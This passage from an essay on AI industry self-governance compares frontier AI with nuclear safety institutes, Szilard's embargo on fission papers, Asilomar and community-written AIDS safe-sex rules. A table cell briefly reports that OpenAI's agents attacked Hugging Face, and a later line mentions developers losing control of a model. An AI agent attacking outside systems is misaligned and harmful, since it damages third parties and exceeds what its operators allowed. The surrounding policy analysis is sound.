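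Most of the institute's influence comes from peer pressure, but it can also apply stronger pressure through the industry's insurer and the regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the industry's mutual insurer uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums, and that the institute once got a plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that the institute had twice shown the regulator its own assessments, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

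*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that AI developers share a reputation too. However, they don't share the bill for each other's accidents. Suppose five developers had to split equally the cost of a $20 billion accident at any of them. Each would lose $4 billion because of a rival's mistake, so each would have good reason to want inspectors in its rivals' offices. But sharing the bill would also weaken each company's reason to prevent its own accidents. A precaution worth $2 billion a year to a company that paid the whole cost would be worth only $400 million a year to one that paid a fifth. The other four would gain the remaining $1.6 billion, so they would have to insist on the precaution. Without inspections, a shared bill could make the industry more careless.

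Competition is a bigger obstacle. Government regulation limited competition between the utilities, so a utility wouldn't lose business by showing another how it had fixed a faulty pump. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine its training methods might lose its lead.

Newcomers are now testing the nuclear model as well. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Several said it was too early or did not commit themselves, and Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join. The regulator is planning fewer inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture so strong, but that culture developed with the regulator there to back it up. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered recommending an institute like INPO for oil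 companies. Its co-chairman said the institute would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### What makes self-governance likelier

Loke (2021) looked for precedents for AI in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He collected 20 leads, spent an hour or two on each, and scored them on whether private actors led the effort, whether the danger fell on third parties and whether technology was involved. Only six were broadly similar to AI and well enough documented to study. Most of the six, including Asilomar and DNA screening, come from biology.

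Another of the six is the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign, from 1939, to stop colleagues publishing research that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. Physicists who wanted credit for their discoveries refused at first. Szilard then proposed that journals record when a paper arrived but delay printing it, and some agreed. But Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the weapon was a serious possibility. After the war Congress made such research secret by law.

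From these cases Loke drew five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely. The table applies them to frontier AI.

| Factor | Earlier cases | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is salient | War in Europe; worrying DNA experiments; the anthrax attacks of 2001 | Present since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Government may step in | Biologists at Asilomar wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders | Mixed: state laws and bills in Congress, but a president who opposes a federal statute |
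| The field is small | Szilard could contact leading physicists himself; four companies held 80% of the synthetic DNA market | Few companies, but they are in rival countries |
| Gatekeepers help | Scientific journals; drug companies that bought DNA | Weak so far |
| Respected scientists help | Enrico Fermi; Berg and Baltimore | Strong: Yoshua Bengio and several companies' chief scientists |

The clearest difference is that AI lacks strong gatekeepers. A journal could hold back a physicist's paper, but an AI company does not need a journal to release a model. The companies that sell chips and computing power could refuse to supply a reckless developer, but they would lose a valuable customer. Business customers could demand safeguards, as the drug companies did, though they mainly want products that work. The US government probably comes closest to a gatekeeper at present, if officials really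 are deciding who can use the newest models.

The support of scientists also counts for less than it did in 1974, when Berg could stop his own experiments. Bengio has no say over what Google trains, and the chief scientists who signed July's statement asked for a way to slow down together.

Loke acknowledged that the scores were subjective, that six cases are very few, and that no single factor was decisive. A larger problem with applying the list to AI is that it mainly concerns whether companies or scientists will try to govern themselves, and AI developers are already trying. The chemical industry had a notorious disaster, an angry public, and a trade association that could expel members, yet the association's members did no better than other companies. At this stage, it seems to matter more whether an outsider can check the work and punish a company that hasn't done it.

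### Rules written by the people at risk

The people who wrote the rules in these industries were rarely those who would suffer most if the rules failed. Berg's colleagues were a partial exception, since a biologist would probably be the first person infected by anything that escaped from the laboratory. But the people living beside chemical plants did not write Responsible Care, and people who might die in an epidemic were not represented in the DNA companies' consortium.

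Callen, Berkowitz and Campbell could catch infections and pass them on, and they had to live with any rule they proposed. They risked their own and their friends' lives if a rule was too lax, and would have to give up sex and affection if it was too strict. So they had good reason to look for precautions that were both effective and bearable, and they knew enough about other men's lives to suggest what to say in a bathhouse. Even with these incentives and this knowledge, they were wrong about the cause of AIDS.

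Bathhouse owners had more in common with an AI company, because they made money from risks their customers took. Gay men would have had less reason to trust a safe-sex guide written by the owners, even if it gave the same advice.

The most advanced AI puts nearly everyone at risk, but hardly anyone can take the necessary precautions. Members of the public cannot stop a developer from losing control of a model by writing rules for their own conduct. They can ask for a say in the developer's conduct, as the men in Denver did with doctors and AIDS organisations, but those men had no power to insist on it. The review board in Cambridge had some power to insist, because Harvard and MIT knew that the city might otherwise ban their research.
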